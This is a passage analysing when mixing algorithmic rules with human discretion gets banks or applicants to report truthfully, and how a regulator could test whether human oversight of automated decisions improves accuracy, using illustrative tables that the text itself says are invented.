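Suppose 40% of banks have high standards. The best rule gives a bank that reports high standards a one-in-three chance of a score of 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. A bank that reports low standards gets a score of 1/9 for certain. Banks dislike risk. A score of *a* is worth √*a* to them, so either report has an expected value of 1/3. The payoffs below are new calculations from Iakovlev's formulas.

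| What happens | Auditor's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Banks report truthfully | 0.67 |
| The auditor ignores reports and scores every bank 0 | 0.60 |
| Every bank reports low standards | 0.58 |
| Every bank reports high standards | 0.53 |

The rule works well if banks tell the truth, but it gives them no reason to. Having a human decide everything doesn't solve the problem, because the banks' reports may still be uninformative, and the human would then ignore them. Iakovlev proves that neither full automation nor full discretion can guarantee the principal more than she would get with no reports.

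A mixture of rule and human decisions can sometimes get banks to reveal their standards. Suppose a human would give a higher score the surer they were of a bank's standards, and would give 0 or 1 only when certain. The rule decides half of the cases, giving 1 for a "high" report and 0 for a "low" one. The human decides the other half, and banks don't know in advance who will decide theirs. For both reports to remain equally attractive, the human must do the opposite of the rule, giving 0 for "high" and 1 for "low". A human will do that only if every bank that reports "low" has high standards and no bank that reports "high" does, so the reports fully reveal the banks' standards, but with the labels reversed.

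This version greatly lowers the principal's payoff, because the rule gives the wrong score in every case it decides. But the more cases the rule decides, the less it has to counteract the human. The gap between its two scores can shrink from 1 to 0.11 if it decides 90% of cases, and to 0.01 if it decides 99%. The principal can automate almost all cases, as long as there is still some chance that a human will decide. In a health insurance example, the insurer's payoff is 0.21 with no communication. The best partly automated system guarantees about 0.23, while full automation could reach 0.27, but only if applicants cooperate.

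The human in this model knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, so the argument for keeping a human doesn't depend on private information. But the guarantee has a large exception, the case in which everyone sends the same report. No system of this kind can prevent that, though Iakovlev cites evidence that people tend to avoid it. The human must also draw the right conclusions from what people report, and the experiments on how people combine evidence give some reason to doubt that the human will. Even if the model is right, it supports giving a small, unpredictable share of cases to a human, which is very different from requiring a human to decide every case.

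### What a regulator could measure

Ordinary compliance tests don't easily capture whether human oversight is effective, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A regulator can check that overseers have training and a stop button. To learn whether the overseers improve decisions, it needs to compare the accuracy of the algorithm alone, the human alone and the two together on the same cases. Here are invented results from three offices.

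| Office | Algorithm alone | Human alone | Together | Share of cases overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80% | 89% | 12% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 82% | 10% |
| C | 85% | 80% | 85% | 0% |

All three offices could have the same training and the same stop button. Office A should keep its humans in the loop, and Office B should consider selective automation. Office C is already automating its decisions, even if it tells customers otherwise.

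The AI Act already requires providers to document one of these figures, the system's expected accuracy. Measuring how accurately staff decide on their own requires some of them to decide cases without seeing the prediction, while others decide the same cases with it.

It is easier to compare the algorithm alone with the human and algorithm together, because an auditor needs the right answers only for cases where the human overrules the algorithm. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the human makes decisions worse when more than half of the overrides are wrong. In Office B, 65% are wrong, and a random sample of about 90 overrides would usually be enough to detect the problem. If one kind of mistake is worse, the auditor should give it more weight. Breaking the results down by forecast would also show which cases to automate.

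Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require something so costly for every high-risk system. Checking overrides is cheaper, but it is possible only if the records still exist. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a tool like Allegheny's, which predicts events up to two years ahead.

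Accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't show whether staff would notice a faulty prediction. A regulator could test that separately by planting a few in past cases and counting how many the staff catch.
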